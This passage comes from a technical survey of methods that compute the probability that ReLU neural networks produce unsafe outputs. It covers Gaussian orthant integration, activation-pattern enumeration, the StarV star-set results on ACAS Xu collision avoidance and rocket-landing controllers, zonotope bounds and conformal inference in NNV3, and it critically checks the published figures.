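With m inequalities, the result is an integral over a cube of dimension m − 1, which a program approximates by averaging the integrand over many points. Quasi-random points, which fill the cube more evenly than random ones, usually reduce the error faster. Hothorn, Bretz and Genz describe the version in the widely used package mvtnorm in *On Multivariate t and Gauss Probabilities in R*. In their example with three correlated variables, the program returns the probability 0.828 with an estimated error of 4.7 · 10⁻⁷.

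The error estimate comes from shifting the whole set of points in a random direction and repeating the calculation, usually about ten times. The spread of the results is statistical evidence, not proof, of how far their average is from the true value. If a small part of the cube contributes most of the integral, all the shifted sets may miss it, in which case the results agree closely but are all too small.

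Botev (2016), in *The Normal Law Under Linear Restrictions*, calls this variance estimate notoriously unreliable and changes how the points are drawn. His method shifts the mean of each normal variable so that the points fall more often where the integrand is large, and corrects for the shift with a weight. It chooses the shifts that minimize the largest possible weighted value. Botev tested his method and Genz's on 100 random correlation matrices, computing the probability that 100 variables all exceed −1/2. The median estimated relative error was 0.17 per cent for Botev's method and 1.00 per cent for Genz's, and the largest estimated errors were 0.44 per cent and 9.14 per cent, respectively.

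The method also produces a guaranteed upper bound, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. Botev adds a lower bound from a simpler distribution with independent variables. For the probability that 20 particular correlated variables all lie between 1/2 and 1, the bounds are 1.774 · 10⁻³⁸ and 1.869 · 10⁻³⁸. Genz's method gives 1.65 · 10⁻³⁸, which is below the lower bound, though its estimated error of 37 per cent shows that this value is imprecise. A program that also controls rounding and the accuracy of its optimisation could use the two bounds as a certificate.

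Some methods use no random points. An algorithm by Miwa, Hayter and Kuriki computes orthant probabilities on a fixed grid, and *New Numerical Algorithm for Multivariate Normal Probabilities in Package mvtnorm* (Mi, Miwa and Hothorn, 2009) made it available in R. According to Botev, the algorithm's running time grows factorially with the number of variables and becomes too long above about ten.

### Covariance matrices without an inverse

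Chaudhari and Moura state their formula for invertible covariance matrices. They note that the covariance matrix is not invertible when there are more hidden neurons than inputs, because the neurons' values then depend on too few random numbers. With two or more hidden layers, it is never invertible. Within a fixed pattern, the first layer's values determine all the later ones, so h lies in a lower-dimensional space. Their formula for the output density has the same problem even with one hidden layer, because it appends the output to h.

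The orthant probability is still correct, but one cannot compute it by integrating an ordinary density over the orthant. The number of independent variables is at most the smaller of the number of inputs and the width of the first layer. A network with 784 inputs and three layers of 16 neurons therefore leads to integrals in at most 16 dimensions, with 48 inequalities. With two inputs, integrating over a polygon in the input plane is simpler.

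Botev's method requires at least as many variables as inequalities, so it does not apply directly here. The mvtnorm routine does accept such matrices, according to its R Documentation page, *pmvnorm {mvtnorm}*. In *Properties and Calculation of Singular Normal Distributions*, Henrion and Szantai (2005) rewrite the probability as a sum of ordinary Gaussian probabilities and report that this works well in moderate dimensions.

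For a triangle in the plane, one can get such a sum by inclusion and exclusion. Add the third neuron from earlier, which switches where f = 1/2. The pattern (1, 1, 0) then has the three inequalities h₁ > 0, h₂ > 0 and h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1/2. Start from 1, subtract the probability that each inequality fails, and add back the probability that each pair fails. All three cannot fail at once. The result is

1 − 0.760 − 0.500 − 0.227 + 0.380 + 0.088 + 0.026 = 0.007.

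No term involves more than two inequalities. But the terms nearly cancel, so each needs more correct digits than the answer.

*Integrals over Gaussians under Linear Domain Constraints* (Gessner, Kanjilal and Hennig, 2019) presents a sampling method for polytopes with many inequalities. The method first moves all the faces outwards until about half of the random inputs satisfy the inequalities. It then draws new inputs from this larger polytope, moves the faces inwards until about half of those inputs remain inside, and repeats until it reaches the original polytope. The product of the fractions estimates the original polytope's probability. A probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 30 rounds, whereas plain sampling would need billions of inputs to hit the polytope a few times. The error is again statistical. The paper also mentions expectation propagation, which is faster and replaces the truncated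 density with a Gaussian, but its accuracy isn't guaranteed and its estimate is sometimes far from the true value.

Chaudhari and Moura suggest changing to fewer variables or replacing the covariance matrix with its diagonal. The second option treats all the neurons as independent, so the probability of a pattern becomes a simple product. They write that this works reasonably well in practice but give no figures for the error. In the three-neuron network it is large:

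| Pattern | Exact probability | Diagonal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.048 | 0.103 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0.072 | 0.017 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.105 | 0.243 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.007 | 0.093 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.113 | 0.027 |

Adding the rows in which the third neuron is off gives a probability of 0.540 that f ≤ 1/2, but the approximation gives 0.818. The first two neurons are independent here, so the whole error comes from ignoring how the third depends on them. Checking that the probabilities add up to 1 does not reveal the error. For every pattern of the earlier layers, the approximate probabilities of the next layer's patterns add up to 1, so the total over all conceivable patterns is always 1.

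### Truncated Gaussians in the output

Given that the input lies in a particular region, its distribution is a truncated Gaussian, which is the original density set to zero outside the region and rescaled. The network applies a single affine map to all inputs in that region. The output distribution is therefore a mixture with one component for each pair of a region and a Gaussian in the input mixture, and the orthant probabilities determine the weights.

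Chaudhari and Moura describe these components as truncated Gaussians too. This is correct where the affine map sends different inputs to different outputs. Where it merges inputs, the component is the image of a truncated Gaussian and can have another shape. In the two-neuron network with standard normal inputs, the pattern (1, 1) has f = 2x₁ − 1, and x₂ must lie between 1 − x₁ and x₁. With φ for the standard normal density, this region contributes

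½ φ(x₁) · (Φ(x₁) − Φ(1 − x₁)), where x₁ = (t + 1)/2,

to the density of the output at t > 0. The first factor is a Gaussian density in t. The second is 0 at t = 0, where the region comes to a point, and rises towards 1. The formula in the preprint omits the second factor, so its density is largest at t = 0, where the true contribution is zero.

The other three regions are simpler. The patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) contribute true truncated Gaussians because h₁ and h₂ are independent, and (0, 0) contributes a point mass of 0.380 at zero.

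Long before anyone computed such mixtures, researchers had exact formulas for the mean and variance. If a neuron's value is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean after the ReLU is

σ φ(μ/σ) + μ Φ(μ/σ).

In 2018, Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem derived the mean and variance of the output for a network with one hidden layer, but their variance formula required inputs with mean zero. *Network Moments* (Alfadly, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) removed this restriction. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (Thompson and McCrory, 2026) expresses the variance through one- and two-dimensional Gaussian integrals, without the infinite series of an earlier formula. Thompson and McCrory tested their formula on a network with 12 hidden neurons that estimates the condition of lithium-ion cells from two inputs. The difference between their result and a sampled estimate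 shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, as expected if all the error comes from sampling.

For deeper networks, most of these methods treat each layer's pre-ReLU values as Gaussian. Thompson and McCrory point out that this is exact only for the first hidden layer. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024) make the same approximation in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*. Their means and variances were closer to sampled values than those from the 2018 method, and they attribute this to keeping the network's structure instead of linearising it.

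A Gaussian approximation can give poor probabilities even when its mean and variance are accurate. In the two-neuron network with standard normal inputs, the exact mean of f is 0.200 + 0.564 = 0.764 and the exact standard deviation is 0.960. A Gaussian with these values gives P(f ≤ 1/2) = 0.392, while the exact value is 0.540. It also gives a probability of 0.213 for negative outputs, which never occur. In the upper tail, the exact probability that f exceeds 4 is 0.0078, but the Gaussian gives 0.0004, which underestimates the risk of such a large output by a factor of about 20.

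### Experiments on small networks

Chaudhari and Moura first tested their formulas on the moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. Their network had two inputs and three hidden layers of four neurons, giving 4,096 conceivable patterns, few enough to enumerate. For Gaussian noise around two test points, the computed pattern probabilities and output distributions agreed closely with those from a million samples. The stacked covariance matrix here has 12 rows but a rank of at most 2, and Chaudhari and Moura do not specify how they dealt with this.

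They then fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to each class and computed a false positive rate of 14.49 per cent and a false negative rate of 8.76 per cent. Samples of the dataset gave 13.10 and 9.78 per cent. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, which with a million samples would explain only a few hundredths of a percentage point. The differences probably arise because the mixtures do not fit the crescents perfectly, although approximate integration could also contribute. Sampling from the fitted mixtures would distinguish the two causes.

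### Searching for the likely patterns

Larger networks have too many patterns to try them all, so Chaudhari and Moura search for the probable ones layer by layer. For each neuron in the first layer, they compute the probability that it is on. If this is far enough from 1/2, they fix the neuron in its likelier state. They leave the remaining neurons free and list every combination of their states. For each combination they compute the affine map to the next layer and repeat the procedure there. To limit the branching, they leave at most 10 neurons free in a layer. (The preprint applies this limit to the fixed neurons, which cannot be what they meant.)

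This method was tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. The images of each digit were modelled as one Gaussian with the mean and covariance of that digit's training images. The experiment measured how many test images had an activation pattern on that digit's list.

| Threshold | A neuron stays free if its probability of being on is between | Lowest digit | Average | Highest digit |
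|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 1% | 6% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 12% | 18% | 31% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 34% | 44% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 63% | 83% | 100% |

At the widest threshold, the lists for the digits 0, 3, 5 and 7 covered 100 per cent of the test images after rounding, but the list for 2 missed 37 per cent. The results omit the lists' lengths, so this coverage is hard to judge. With up to 10 free neurons in each of three layers, a list can have up to 2³⁰ entries, or about a billion.

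In another test with 32 neurons per layer, Chaudhari and Moura used the search to study how much the network stretches or shrinks small changes in its input. They added Gaussian noise to 100 test images from MNIST and from Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. The distribution of the stretching factors, the singular values of the matrix Aⱼ, resembled the one from 2,000 random samples.

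The search has a weakness in the later layers because it computes a neuron's probability from all inputs instead of only those in the region selected by the earlier layers. In the three-neuron network with a threshold of 0.27, both neurons of the first layer stay free. When both are on, the third neuron's value is 2x₁ − 3/2, which is positive for 23 per cent of all inputs, so the search fixes the neuron as off. But among the inputs that turn on the first two neurons, the third is on 94 per cent of the time. The search keeps the pattern (1, 1, 0), with probability 0.007, and drops (1, 1, 1), with probability 0.113. It makes the same mistake after (1, 0), where it drops a pattern with probability 0.072 and keeps one with probability 0.048.

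### A guaranteed interval from a partial list

Even a poorly chosen list of patterns gives a valid interval for the output probability if the patterns' probabilities are correct. The search above finds five of the seven patterns, with a total probability of 0.815. Four of these, (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), have f ≤ 1/2 throughout their regions, so their total probability, 0.540, is the lower bound.

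The interval is as wide as the missing probability, 0.185, so its upper bound is 0.725. Here the true value equals the lower bound, because f exceeds 1/2 on both missing patterns.

For a proof, each listed probability needs a guaranteed bound instead of an estimate, but lower bounds are enough. Split every listed region into the part whose outputs are in the output set S and the part whose outputs are not. Then

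Σ (lower bounds for the parts inside S) ≤ P(f(X) ∈ S) ≤ 1 − Σ (lower bounds for the parts outside S).

The interval's width is now the missing probability plus the total amount by which the lower bounds fall short of the true probabilities. If the program has only Genz-type estimates, the same sums give an approximate interval whose endpoints have statistical errors.

One can also bound the missing probability before integrating over any region. Whenever the search fixes a neuron, the probability of the inputs it drops is at most that of the discarded state over all inputs, which takes one evaluation of Φ to compute. In the example, the two dropped branches have probabilities of at most 0.144 and 0.227, so the list misses at most 0.371, compared with an actual figure of 0.185. With the widest MNIST threshold, fixing a single neuron can discard a state with almost 10 per cent probability,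 and the bounds for 16 neurons can add up to more than 1. To verify a limit of one failure in a million, the search would have to keep the sum over all dropped branches below that limit, which would leave far more neurons free and make the list much longer.

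## Aircraft collision avoidance with probabilistic star sets

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, and the neural networks that reproduce its advice have become a standard test for verification tools. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each and outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one for each weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system recommends the advisory with the lowest score.

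Some of the networks violate standard safety properties. Property 2 concerns a distant and much slower intruder, and a network violates it if "clear of conflict" gets the highest score. Properties 3 and 4 concern an intruder close ahead, approaching in property 3 and moving away at a lower speed in property 4. A network violates either of these if "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score. Each violation can be written as four linear inequalities in the scores, so the unsafe set is a polytope.

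Tran and colleagues compute the probability of such a violation. Their tool, StarV, splits the input box layer by layer and stores each piece as a star set.

### Star sets

A star set consists of a centre c, basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ and a polytope of allowed weights, according to the definition that Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*, use. It contains the points

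c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where Cα ≤ d.

An affine map x ↦ Wx + b changes the centre to Wc + b and each basis vector to Wvⱼ. The constraints on the weights stay as they are, however many there are. Cutting the star with a half-space h·x ≤ g adds one constraint,

(h·v₁)α₁ + … + (h·vₘ)αₘ ≤ g − h·c,

and leaves the centre and the basis alone.

A polytope stored as inequalities in x is just as easy to cut but harder to map. ReLU layers often flatten a polytope, and finding the inequalities of the flattened image requires eliminating variables, which can increase the number of inequalities exponentially. *NNV* (2020), which describes an earlier tool based on star sets, excludes a polyhedron method from its comparison because that method timed out on most ACAS Xu networks.

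If the weights of the first star are the inputs, the star in layer l has centre dₗ and its basis vectors are the columns of Cₗ, except in the coordinates that the ReLU has set to zero. The vector dₗ and the matrix Cₗ come from the recursion for an activation pattern. The star's constraints describe the activation region.

### The exact algorithm

The algorithm is the layer-by-layer splitting described earlier, applied to one star at a time:

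1. Apply the layer's affine map to the centre and the basis.
2. Find the smallest and largest value of the next neuron over the star, using two linear programs.
3. If the neuron is never negative, leave the star unchanged. If it is never positive, set that neuron's coordinate to zero in the centre and in every basis vector.
4. If the neuron takes both signs, make two copies of the star. Add the constraint that the neuron is at most zero to one copy and set the coordinate to zero there. Add the opposite constraint to the other copy.
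5. Repeat for the remaining neurons of the layer, then go on to the next layer.

In the two-neuron network on the unit square, the first star has centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and weights between 0 and 1. The first layer moves the centre to (−1, 0) and turns the basis vectors into (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the neurons have the values

h₁ = −1 + α₁ + α₂ and h₂ = α₁ − α₂.

The first neuron's input ranges from −1 to 1, so the algorithm splits the star. One half gets the constraint α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1, and the ReLU sets its first coordinate to zero. The other half gets the constraint α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1. The second neuron's input still ranges from −1 to 1 on both halves, so the algorithm splits each again. The output layer adds the two coordinates.

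| Pattern | Constraints on the weights, besides 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 | Output | Range of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1, α₁ ≤ α₂ | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1, α₁ ≤ α₂ | −1 + α₁ + α₂ | 0 to 1 |
| (0, 1) | α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1, α₁ ≥ α₂ | α₁ − α₂ | 0 to 1 |
| (1, 1) | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1, α₁ ≥ α₂ | −1 + 2α₁ | 0 to 1 |

### Adding a distribution for the weights

*ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines a ProbStar as a star set whose weights follow a Gaussian distribution. The probability of a ProbStar is the probability that its weights satisfy the constraints Cα ≤ d. To find the probability of a violation, StarV intersects every output star with the unsafe set, which adds a few constraints, and sums the probabilities of the resulting sets.

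In the ACAS Xu experiments, the inputs are independent and each has its mean at the midpoint of its allowed interval. The standard deviation is a sixth of the interval's length, so the ends lie three standard deviations from the mean. On the unit square, this gives each weight a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/6. If outputs of 1/2 or more are unsafe, the star (0, 0) has no unsafe outputs. The stars (1, 0) and (0, 1) contribute 0.00766 each and the star (1, 1) contributes 0.0610, so the total probability of an unsafe output is 0.0763.

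Three of the four output stars are the same interval from 0 to 1. The intervals alone don't show how probable each star is or whether the stars come from the same inputs. The weights contain this information because the algorithm never replaces them. A star in the last layer still has the weights of the input box, with extra constraints. Every split gives the two halves opposite constraints, so the sets of weights overlap only on boundaries, and adding their probabilities counts no input twice.

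A truncated Gaussian should have a total probability of 1, but the Gaussian weights above give the square a total probability of 0.9973² = 0.9946. Dividing 0.0763 by this number gives 0.0767, the violation probability for an input known to be in the square. StarV skips this division and lists the probability of the input box separately, as 0.986574 for properties 2 and 3 and 0.989244 for property 4. These are the fifth and fourth powers of 0.9973, because five inputs are random in properties 2 and 3 but only four in property 4, where the intruder's heading is fixed.

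### Results for the collision avoidance networks

Tran and colleagues ran 90 queries on properties 2, 3 and 4 in about 24 hours with 16 cores. Each query took between 5 seconds and 2 hours. They give details for three of the networks. Network "1-6" is the one for the first previous advisory and the sixth time value. The rows marked "filtered" come from a faster mode that discards stars with a probability below 10⁻⁵.

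| Property and network | Output stars | Stars that reach the unsafe set | Violation probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, network 1-6 | 376,352 | 80,621 | 9.07 · 10⁻⁶ | 1,287 s |
| 2, network 1-6, filtered | 4,874 | 2,662 | 3.88 · 10⁻⁶ to 0.0538 | 228 s |
| 3, network 1-7 | 500 | 500 | 0.986574 | 7.5 s |
| 3, network 1-7, filtered | 190 | 190 | 0.984972 to 0.985307 | 6.6 s |
| 4, network 1-9 | 471 | 471 | 0.989244 | 7.2 s |
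| 4, network 1-9, filtered | 142 | 142 | 0.989244 | 5.4 s |

A verifier that only checks whether a property holds can stop at the first counterexample. For property 2 on network 1-6, the verifier NNenum found one in 1.6 seconds, and Marabou, another verifier, took 167 seconds.

The 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible activation patterns, but with five inputs the estimate for random weights is only 300⁵/5!, or about 20 billion regions, over the whole input space. Each property restricts the inputs to a box. In properties 3 and 4 the box is small in every direction, so most neurons keep the same sign throughout. Each of these neurons takes two linear programs per star but causes no split, and about 500 regions remain. In property 2 the intruder's direction and heading can take any value on the full circle, which is why there are many more stars. In all three cases the integrals have at most five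 dimensions, however many neurons the network has.

Exact enumeration can be slow even for a small box. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, limited exact enumeration with star sets to 15 minutes per query. It timed out on 9 of 20 queries about property 3 and 8 of 20 about property 4.

### How exact the probabilities are

As with the other methods for Gaussian inputs, the enumeration is exact but the integrals are numerical estimates. The published figures contain enough repetition to check these estimates.

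Using their own method, Goubault and Putot (2024) prove in *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* that network 1-7 violates property 3 for every input in the box. The violation probability, before division, must therefore equal the probability of the box, 0.986574, and the full enumeration in StarV gives this value. The figure published with the first version of the method in 2023, which Goubault and Putot quote, was 0.976871, almost one percentage point too low. The filtered interval in the table also misses the correct value, by about 0.0013, although an interval obtained by discarding stars would always contain it if the integrals were exact.

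The disagreement on network 1-6 is much larger in relative terms. The 2023 figure for property 2 was 1.87 · 10⁻⁵ and the later one is 9.07 · 10⁻⁶, so only the first exceeds a limit of 10⁻⁵. Tran and colleagues also drew 10 million random inputs for comparison, which took 223 seconds, and found four violations, a rate of 4 · 10⁻⁷. A probability of 9.07 · 10⁻⁶ would produce about 90 violations on average, and even the lower end of the filtered interval would produce 39, so chance cannot plausibly explain the gap.

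Tran and colleagues do not comment on the difference. Either the samples came from another distribution or the integrals are wrong. The second explanation is plausible because the 80,621 unsafe pieces have an average probability of only about 10⁻¹⁰ each. If the integration routine errs by 10⁻¹⁰ in the same direction on every piece, the errors could double the sum or reduce it to almost zero, even though each integral is accurate to nine decimal places. The list of stars and the conclusion that violations exist are still reliable.

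The input distribution is also assumed, as it was for the uncertain measurements. Nothing suggests that the distances, angles and speeds of real intruders follow independent Gaussian distributions centred in the middle of a test box. In the two-neuron network, changing the inputs from uniform to truncated Gaussian reduces the probability of an output of 1/2 or more from 5/16 to 0.0767, about a quarter of its original value.

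### Discarding improbable stars

The filtered mode drops improbable stars between layers and then bounds the violation probability in the same way as for any partial list of regions. The upper bound counts all outputs of the dropped stars as unsafe.

The upper bound deteriorates quickly with filtering, as the results for network 1-6 show. In the full enumeration, the average star has a probability of 2.6 · 10⁻⁶, which is below the filtering threshold of 10⁻⁵. Filtering reduces the time from 21 minutes to 4 but drops stars with a total probability of 0.0538. Each dropped star is below the threshold, so there must be at least 5,000 of them. The resulting interval includes violation rates from one in 250,000 encounters to one in 20. Filtering may save no time on easy queries. In the 2023 results, network 1-7 took 4.7 seconds with filtering and 3.6 seconds with full enumeration.

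Yes-or-no verification has another way to limit the number of stars. Antal and colleagues describe how to avoid the split of a neuron whose value x lies between l < 0 and u > 0. The ReLU's output becomes a new weight β that only has to satisfy

β ≥ 0, β ≥ x and β ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

These three lines enclose the graph of the ReLU in a triangle. For the first neuron of the running example, l = −1 and u = 1, so β can take any value between max(0, h₁) and (h₁ + 1)/2. This approximation keeps a single star, and in the *NNV* experiments it was enough to prove property 3 for 29 of the 45 networks. But the input no longer determines β, so the probabilities of its values can't be computed from the Gaussian distribution of the inputs. A probabilistic version has to treat every such star as a set of possible outputs and check only whether all of them, or none, are unsafe.

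### Boxes and zonotopes instead of regions

Goubault and Putot's method divides each input's range into intervals and computes the probability of each interval from that input's distribution function. Each combination of intervals, one per input, forms a box, and if the inputs are independent, the box's probability is the product of the intervals' probabilities. The method propagates each box through the network as a zonotope, a star set whose weights are constrained only to lie between −1 and 1, and encloses the output of each ReLU instead of splitting the set. The total probability of the boxes whose outputs are all unsafe is a lower bound on the violation probability, and the total probability of the boxes that may have an unsafe output is an upper bound.

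The bounds are guaranteed because computing them never requires integrating over a polytope. Goubault and Putot show how fast they tighten on a network that adds ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with x₁ uniform between −2 and 2 and x₂ uniform between −1 and 1. The sum is at least 2 exactly when x₁ ≥ 1, so the true probability is 1/4. The bounds are 0.2 and 0.3 with 10 intervals per input, 0.25 and 0.26 with 100, and 0.25 and 0.251 with 1,000. The last calculation takes 3 seconds for two inputs, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

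For property 2, Goubault and Putot used 5 · 80 · 50 · 6 · 5 = 600,000 boxes. The finest cuts are in the intruder's direction and heading, the two inputs that cover the full circle. The next table compares their bounds with the ProbStar results from 2023.

| Property and network | All stars | Time | Filtered at 10⁻⁵ | Time | Zonotopes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1-6 | 0.00002 | 1,424 s | 0.000003 to 0.053 | 207 s | 0 to 0.020 | 46 s |
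| 2, 2-2 | 0.0354 | 2,102 s | 0.020 to 0.094 | 299 s | 0.004 to 0.081 | 48 s |
| 2, 2-9 | 0.0010 | 4,561 s | 0.0003 to 0.107 | 505 s | 0 to 0.077 | 51 s |
| 2, 3-1 | 0.0445 | 1,086 s | 0.031 to 0.073 | 203 s | 0.017 to 0.088 | 44 s |
| 2, 3-6 | 0.0336 | 5,224 s | 0.021 to 0.107 | 452 s | 0.017 to 0.111 | 52 s |
| 2, 3-7 | 0.0040 | 2,598 s | 0.002 to 0.075 | 331 s | 0.0001 to 0.136 | 44 s |
| 2, 4-1 | 0.0023 | 1,871 s | 0.001 to 0.072 | 305 s | 0.00001 to 0.054 | 41 s |
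| 2, 4-7 | 0.0410 | 3,408 s | 0.021 to 0.108 | 419 s | 0.013 to 0.106 | 44 s |
| 2, 5-3 | 2 · 10⁻⁹ | 419 s | 2 · 10⁻⁹ to 0.033 | 140 s | 0 to 0.039 | 40 s |
| 3, 1-7 | 0.977 | 3.6 s | 0.9801 to 0.9804 | 4.7 s | 1 to 1 | 0.3 s |
| 4, 1-9 | 0.989 | 3.6 s | 0.9796 to 0.9800 | 3.6 s | 1 to 1 | 0.2 s |

On property 2, the zonotope method is 3 to 10 times as fast as the filtered stars. It also provides a guarantee that the filtered stars do not, but its interval is narrower for only three of the nine networks and wider for the other six.

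The times need some correction in both directions. The ProbStars times come from the 2023 publication and were measured on a slightly faster computer. When Goubault and Putot repeated a few of the analyses on their own machine with four and eight cores, ProbStars took about 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as published. However, they chose the cuts for their own method by hand. An automatic search took 112 seconds on network 1-6 and stopped at a wider interval, from 0 to 0.028.

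The zonotope method accepts any input distribution, and even a family of distributions, such as a Gaussian whose mean lies between 0 and 1, but the published version requires independent inputs. In a later seminar, *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda extend the simpler interval version of the method to dependent inputs. They compute the boxes' probabilities from a copula, a function that describes the dependence separately from the individual distributions. The ReLU produces an atom at zero, below which the copula is no longer unique, so they merge all the intervals at or below zero into one.

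*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses boxes but chooses where to cut them using random samples near the boundary of the unsafe set. Its intervals for the nine property 2 networks are 0.015 to 0.076 wide, compared with 0.046 to 0.120 for filtered ProbStars. All these widths include the 0.013 probability that an input lies outside the test box. The paper's program took 47 to 386 seconds on a graphics card, and StarV took 145 to 747 seconds on ordinary processors, so the difference in times reflects the hardware as well as the methods.

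Some entries in that comparison look unreliable. StarV's single-core times are 8.996 times its parallel times for all nine networks, which suggests that Li and colleagues calculated one column from the other. For network 1-6, they give ProbStars an upper bound of 0.997192 on the probability of a safe output. The 2023 lower bound of 2.8 · 10⁻⁶ on the probability of a violation implies an upper bound of 0.999997, so they probably omitted three nines.

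For uniform inputs, *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) reports intervals narrower than 0.7 percentage points within an hour for three networks on property 2.

### Landing a rocket

The second test case for ProbStars is a network that controls the simulated landing of a Falcon 9 first stage. It has nine inputs, among them the rocket's position, speed and tilt, and five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The three outputs are the thrust and angle of the main engine and the thrust of the side nozzles. Property 1 requires the engine angle or the side thrust to counteract the tilt when the rocket is tilted 6 to 20 degrees to the right and still turning that way. Property 2 requires the same when the rocket is tilted and turning to the left. The network has two versions, numbered 0 and 1.

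| Property and network | All stars | Time | Filtered at 10⁻⁵ | Time | Zonotopes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, network 0 | 8.0 · 10⁻⁸ | 5,904 s | 4 · 10⁻⁹ to 0.067 | 1,159 s | 0 to 0.034 | 78 s |
| 2, network 0 | 0 | 13,133 s | 0 to 0.105 | 2,216 s | 0 to 0.014 | 84 s |
| 1, network 1 | 8.7 · 10⁻⁸ | 5,164 s | 0 to 0.054 | 1,230 s | 0 to 0.020 | 81 s |
| 2, network 1 | 0 | 1,496 s | 0 to 0.016 | 449 s | 0 to 0.0006 | 69 s |

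The rocket network has a third as many neurons as an ACAS Xu network, but its longest enumeration took 3.6 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for the longest property 2 query in the previous table. This is probably because it has nine inputs instead of five. For random weights, the estimated number of regions is 100⁹/9!, or about 2.8 trillion, for 100 neurons and nine inputs, compared with 20 billion for 300 neurons and five inputs.

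The zonotope method gives narrower intervals than filtering in all four cases and takes much less time. Neither method comes close to the probabilities from full enumeration. If the requirement were at most one violation in a million, the enumeration would suggest that both networks meet it, but none of the intervals could confirm this. Where the enumeration gives a probability of 0, presumably no star reaches the unsafe set. That would prove, up to the tolerance of the linear programs, that no input in the box violates the property, without relying on any Gaussian integral.

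Li and colleagues repeated the filtered analysis with a threshold of 10⁻³. The four resulting intervals have widths of 0.72, 0.83, 0.55 and 0.36, so they barely constrain the violation probability. Their own method gives widths of 0.65, 0.26, 0.23 and 0.08 with the same threshold.

### Controllers that act over time

StarV also analyses networks that control a physical system step by step. If the system's motion is linear, each time step is another affine map, so the same stars can pass through the controller and the system in turn. Their weights remain those of the initial state. The method still requires a network with piecewise linear activation functions, and it cannot handle nonlinear motion.

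Many requirements for such systems concern the order of events. In Tran's example, a car follows another under adaptive cruise control, and its safe distance is 10 plus 1.4 times its own speed. The event is that, at some time within T steps, the gap is at most the safe distance and stays so for the next five steps. StarV turns a formula for such an event into a list of ProbStars, each describing the initial states for which the event happens in one particular way.

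The sets in this list can overlap, unlike the output stars of a single network. The same initial state may lead to a gap too small from step 3 onwards and also from step 7 onwards. Adding the probabilities would count that state twice, so the exact mode corrects for overlaps by inclusion-exclusion, which takes up to 2ⁿ − 1 terms for n sets. The approximate mode computes only bounds, and the largest probability of a single set is always a lower bound.

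Tran gives the probability of the event as 3.4 · 10⁻⁹ for T = 10, 0.0190 for T = 20 and between 0.0121 and 0.0125 for T = 30. The last two results are inconsistent if they refer to the same initial states, because anything that happens within 20 steps also happens within 30, so the probability cannot fall as T grows. Numerical error or discarded stars could be responsible, but the narrow intervals around the values don't indicate a problem.

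Tran and colleagues report a probability of 0.9512 that the car satisfies another cruise control requirement, for every horizon from 10 to 50 steps. This is most likely the probability of the initial set, with zero violation probability inside it, rather than a sign that the car fails in one case out of 20. It equals the probability that four independent Gaussian variables all lie within 2.5 standard deviations of their means, and a different verification method, which they use for comparison, shows that every trajectory from the initial set satisfies the requirement with a margin. StarV needed 1.8 seconds for 10 steps and 29 seconds for 50, while the other method needed 13 and 357 seconds.

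### The probabilistic mode of NNV3

NNV, the MATLAB tool from which StarV takes many of its star-set algorithms, has also had a probabilistic mode since version 3 (2026). This mode applies conformal inference, a statistical technique that uses errors on sampled data to bound the errors on new data. Unlike ProbStars, it does not enumerate regions or integrate a density.

NNV3 first trains a simpler model to imitate the network. It then draws a fresh set of random inputs, the calibration set, and measures how far the model's output is from the network's on each. It enlarges the model's output set by one of the largest measured errors to get a star set that should contain nearly all of the network's outputs. If this star set does not intersect the unsafe set, NNV3 reports that the property holds.

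Tumlin and colleagues guarantee, with at least 99.9 per cent confidence over the draw of the calibration set, that the output for a new random input lies inside the star set with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent. They use 9,230 calibration inputs, the smallest number for which the second-largest error gives this guarantee. The guarantee applies to the distribution the program samples from, and the outputs of some inputs may fall outside the star set.

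The mode is therefore not exact in any of the senses used for ReLU networks. A positive result shows, with high confidence, that the violation probability is at most 0.001. Lowering that limit to one in a million at the same confidence would require a calibration set of about 9.2 million inputs. However, the number of regions does not matter. Tumlin and colleagues checked three properties of TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images, in about two minutes each. This problem is far beyond what enumeration can handle.

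## The same probabilities from bounds and from samples

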